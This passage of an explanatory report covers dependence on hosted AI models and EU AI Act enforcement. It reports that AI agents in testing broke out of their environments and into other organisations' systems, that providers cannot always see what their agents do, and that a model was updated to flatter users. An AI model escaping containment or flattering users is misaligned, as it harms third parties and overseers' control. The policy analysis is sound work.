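| Open weights on own hardware | Prevents it | Copies keep working | Copies keep working | Copies keep working, though use may become illegal |

A *snapshot* is a dated, fixed version of a hosted model that customers can name in their requests. Customers who stay with one give up later improvements, and have to do all the work of moving in one go when the provider retires it. Even while a snapshot is available, the provider can change the safety classifiers around the model or the chips it runs on, and Anthropic's bugs in 2025 affected models whose weights had not changed.

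OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so researchers can no longer use the API to check the prime-number results. They can still use saved prompts and answers to check the original analysis, but not to ask the model a new question.

How useful a notice period is depends on how long the customer needs to switch. A ChatGPT user with a few favourite prompts may manage in the 15 days' notice given for GPT-4o. A hospital that has to test a new model before using it may need longer than Cursor's 76 days. The provider has to pay to keep the old model running during the notice period, so customers who want a longer one may have to pay for it.

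A contract can set a minimum life for a model or require the provider to report changes. Negotiating one takes lawyers and some bargaining power, so small customers usually have to accept the standard terms. Even a large customer may not get what it needs. Cursor had a custom contract, and OpenAI used a clause in it to leave. A court might later award compensation for a breach, but the customer's program would already have stopped.

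A second supplier is probably the best protection for most businesses. Cursor could take OpenAI's notice fairly calmly because it had one. Keeping a second supplier mainly takes work, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and the customer has to test both regularly. A gateway like PayPal's makes switching easier, since the firm can change the connection in one place.

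An open-weight model protects against most of these problems, but keeping one ready on the customer's own hardware is the most expensive solution, because the chips sit idle until an emergency. Renting one from a third-party host is cheaper. Either way, the customer usually has to accept a somewhat weaker model.

Open-weight models can carry political risks too. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would look into phasing out Chinese models. The committees' report also proposed banning such models from federal contracts, so an American customer may lose business by using Kimi.

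### A payment system that runs on someone else's model

The choice is harder for public services in countries without strong AI companies of their own. Africa has about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to figures cited in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026). Lim describes an imaginary but realistic operator of a country's interbank payment system. It uses a foreign model, hosted in a foreign company's cloud, to sort disputed transactions, draft notes and recommend whether to hold or release a payment. The national regulator holds the operator responsible for mistakes, although the operator can't inspect the weights or stop the provider from changing the model.

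Suppose the model slowly begins to recommend more holds for one kind of merchant. The operator would like to run last month's cases through last month's model to see whether the model or the merchants had changed. If the provider has already replaced that model, the operator can only check its own records and ask the provider for help.

Lim simulated 1.35 million such cases, with different kinds of access and ten ways of controlling the model. The next table shows how often the operator had enough evidence to work out what had gone wrong.

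| Control over the model's version | Failures the operator could explain |
|---|---|
| The provider may change it without notice | 5% |
| The provider announces changes | 83% |
| The version stays fixed | 99.9% |

These figures come from a simulation using only synthetic data, not from a real payment system, and Lim set the rules for when there was enough evidence. He also tested only 20 selected combinations of access, so the operators without notice may also have lacked other things, such as complete records. The ranking is believable, but the size of the gaps reflects his assumptions. The results do suggest that an operator with little bargaining power should ask for notice of changes first, since notice gave most of the benefit of a fixed version and is probably cheaper for the provider to grant.

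The operator can build other protections itself. In the simulation, serious failures fell from 5.5% to 3.1% when the model's actions had to pass through the operator's own gateway, which could block them. Allowing the model fewer kinds of action reduced failures from 4.5% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed successfully from 85% to 60%. Lim counts such losses, along with spending on contracts, audits and extra staff, as disadvantages of not owning the model. Operators in several countries could share the cost of auditing a provider.

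Supporters of sovereign AI would avoid the foreign model. Lim replies that many states can't afford this within the decade, and that partial control is better than none. He concedes that a provider or a foreign government can still withdraw access. A gateway can stop a bad recommendation but can't replace a model that has been withdrawn. Disputes would keep arriving, so the operator has to keep enough trained people to decide them by hand, which reduces the savings that made the model attractive.

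## The EU AI Act: legal powers over hosted models

The payment operator in Lim's example can only ask its foreign provider for help. The European Union also depends mainly on American models, but providers don't want to lose its large market, and the EU requires them to comply with its AI Act of 2024 to sell there. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to question providers of general-purpose models, test the models, impose fines and order a model off the European market. By early December, it had questioned providers but had not used its other powers.

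### When an API counts as the European market

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company has no office in Europe. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there "for distribution or use" in the course of business, whether paid or free. The customer doesn't have to receive a copy. Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, lists APIs alongside downloads and physical copies as a way to place a model on the market. A company that opens its API to customers in Lyon is therefore on the EU market, even if the model runs entirely in Texas. US export law has no such wording, so lawyers could dispute in June whether using Claude Fable 5 over the internet was an export.

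Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a model and offers it under its own name, or one that builds an *AI system*, such as a chatbot or search tool, on a model. A *deployer* only uses such a system in its work. If the Australian broadcaster ABC offered its GPT-3 news search to European readers today, OpenAI would be the provider of the model, Algolia the provider of the system and ABC the deployer. A reader using the search at home would have no duties, because the Act excludes personal use.

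The Act's rules on models have no separate category for cloud hosts. Running Claude on Bedrock does not make Amazon its provider, although Amazon can read prompts there that Anthropic cannot.

### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Nemko Digital explains. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. These duties have applied since August 2025, but EUbusiness notes that providers of models on the market by then, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

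Providers of the most capable models, those with *systemic risk*, must also test the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An open licence does not exempt such a model, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed.

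The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

or nearly four times the threshold. For a model like Kimi K3, the estimate counts only the 50 billion or so parameters that compute each token. Its training would have had to cover about 33 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, even though it has seven times as many parameters as Llama in total.

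The threshold doesn't count computing power used after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally require 10²⁶ training operations, but that a developer might reach with 10²⁴ by letting the model reason for longer or try each problem many times. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*), but only if somebody notices the model first.

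### From questions to recall

The Commission works through its AI Office and usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access through the API or by other technical means, including the source code. An ordinary API account is easy to arrange, but testers would see only what a customer sees. They need a version without the safety classifiers to find out what the weights can do. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers how providers must grant access, according to the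 Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

A European right to test a model may be of little use if the US government forbids the provider to grant access. The provider could then face a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months to test the most important models, partly because of the June export controls. An EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

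Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet duties it has neglected. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue normally comes first. During this dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

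The Act lets the Commission recall a model when this is "necessary and appropriate", without specifying how dangerous the model must be. This leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. But Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law. These include a statement of the exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond, a period the US government did not give Anthropic in June.

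### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
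| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |
| €13 billion | €390 million | €390 million | 3% |

The last row is close to OpenAI's position in 2025, for which ZDFheute calculates a maximum fine of just under €400 million. By late 2026, OpenAI was taking in $10 billion a quarter. A full year at that rate would raise the maximum to about $1.2 billion.

The Commission can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, so a company can't safely stall an investigation. But a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, and a large provider might accept that to release a model on time. It would probably worry more about losing European customers for months.

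### The first requests

In its first requests for information, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

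At first the Commission did not name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). During the summer, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents about this, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

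On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This seriously weakens the reporting duty, because a provider can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

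The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The AI Office may not have enough people to check what it is told. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Political pressure may also slow enforcement. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences how the EU applies the rules.

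### Do tests before release count?

The planned proceedings raise the question of whether the Act covers incidents during testing, and its text is unclear on this. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. But according to a Commission official cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

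The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberately trying out a system outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that breaks out by accident hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development and use. That duty would mean little if the Act never covered events before release. Defence lawyers could reply that the duty applies only to models already on the market, and to risks from developing them further. The outcome may depend on which models the companies were testing and whether European customers could already use them.

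### Recalling a service and recalling a file

If the Commission ordered Anthropic to recall a hosted model, Anthropic could stop serving it in Europe within hours by blocking requests from European addresses and accounts and asking Amazon, Google and Microsoft to do the same. The June order depended on users' nationality, but a European order would depend on where Anthropic offers the model, and a host can check a user's location much more easily than their nationality. A few customers would get around the block by connecting through another country. The model could stay online for the rest of the world.

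A recall would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A hospital in Madrid that used the model to summarise records would lose access on the same day as any criminals who were using it. The Commission could reduce the damage by restricting one function, such as operating other computers autonomously, while leaving the rest available.

A recall would achieve much less against an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. The Commission could order Moonshot AI to stop offering the weights in Europe, but existing copies would keep working, and a European cloud company could keep serving the model unless another rule or authority stopped it. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are directed at the provider, which can't control copies of the weights once they are released, so any effective intervention has to come before release.

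### Making cloud companies check their customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed *know-your-customer checks*, similar to those at banks, for American companies that rent out computing power. These companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

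The proposal rested on two executive orders, from 2021 and 2023. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on training. Critics had also objected to the identity checks. A cloud company would have had to ask all its customers to find out which were foreign. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection that such checks conflict with privacy law.

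The proposal would also have missed much of the misuse of hosted models. It covered services on which customers run software they choose, which someone who only sends prompts to Claude doesn't do. Ansari adds that checks designed for training are hard to apply to everyday use. A company that trains a large model rents thousands of chips for months and is easy to identify, while an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Checking a customer's passport when they open an account also doesn't show who is using the account's key if it is later stolen.

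### What a cloud company can see

How much a cloud company can learn about a model in use depends mostly on who runs the model.

| What the customer does | What the cloud company can observe |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to a model the cloud company serves | The account, the volume and timing of requests and, where settings allow, prompts and answers |
| Rents machines and runs its own copy of a model | The account, the number of chips, the hours and the network traffic, but normally not the prompts |
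| Does the same with *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted in memory | The same, but with a technical barrier to reading the prompts |
| Runs a model on its own hardware | Nothing |

Attackers who want privacy can move down the table, although each step requires more skill or money. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company that can't read the text could monitor unusual use of computing power, for instance to find people searching for software flaws at scale. They doubt that such use will stand out enough. Legitimate work such as the Bun port can also use a lot of computing power, so monitoring volume alone would flag the wrong customers.

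Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and judged that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial service. The ratings assume a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium skill, so they don't show that the controls would catch a more capable attacker. None of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A second person re-rated only seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

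The strongest objection to such monitoring is about privacy. A record of a training run reveals little about any individual, while a week of prompts may contain a diagnosis or an invention not yet patented. A government that has required companies to keep records of prompts for safety reasons may later want them for a tax investigation or to identify a journalist's source. Businesses also have contracts that forbid outsiders to read their data, and they may move to a cloud company in a country with looser rules.

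Goemans and colleagues reply that monitoring can be selective. A program could keep records only when a very accurate test indicated a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a dangerous virus. A person would read them only if the account's computing use was also unusual and did not fit the known work of a verified customer. They concede that nobody has studied in depth whether this would be legal or affordable. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services and would have to comply with any such monitoring requirement.

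Another argument for regulation is that hosts already monitor their customers under rules they write themselves. A law could set limits on this, such as who may read the text, how long a company may store it and how a wrongly accused customer can appeal. The AI Act sets no such limits for cloud hosts. Virkkunen says the Act obliges providers of the most capable models to monitor them after release, but on a service like Bedrock the provider has to arrange this by contract with the host, which can see the requests.

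### What the Act leaves open

The rules work best when one company develops a model, offers it under its own name and leaves it unchanged, but hosted models change often. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later versions of a model as part of the same model's life, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would not clearly count as a new model. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, including what it gives companies that build on the model. But the Act doesn't generally require it to announce each change in advance or keep the old version available. A business that doesn't get the documentation can complain through a special channel described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

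Under the guidelines, someone else who changes the model becomes its provider only if the change took more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would normally not become a provider. The rule protects small companies that adapt a model to their own language or trade, which is a good reason to have it. But it leaves the original developer responsible for assessing a risk that it cannot control once the weights are public.

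Resellers are harder to classify. A reseller that forwards requests under the model's real name has not developed a model, and the original provider remains responsible. If the provider has kept its model out of Europe, the guidelines allow a company that builds the model into its own system to be treated as the provider. But a reseller offering the model there through fraudulent accounts could not write the required documentation without the training records. If it also hid which model it was using, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, customers would not know whose documentation to ask for.

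An agent can divide a job among several providers' models, much as one espionage group switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex. Each provider has to assess the risks of its own model, but none sees the whole job. The company that built the agent does see it, and Goemans and colleagues think that company should take some responsibility when its software makes a model much more capable. Under the Act, the company's duties depend largely on what the system is for, and the stricter rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

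It is also unclear who pays if such an agent breaks into a company's systems. A fine under the AI Act would not compensate the company. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, warns that liability may fall on the developer or the agent's user. Members of the European Parliament from four political groups have asked the Commission for a separate law on AI liability.
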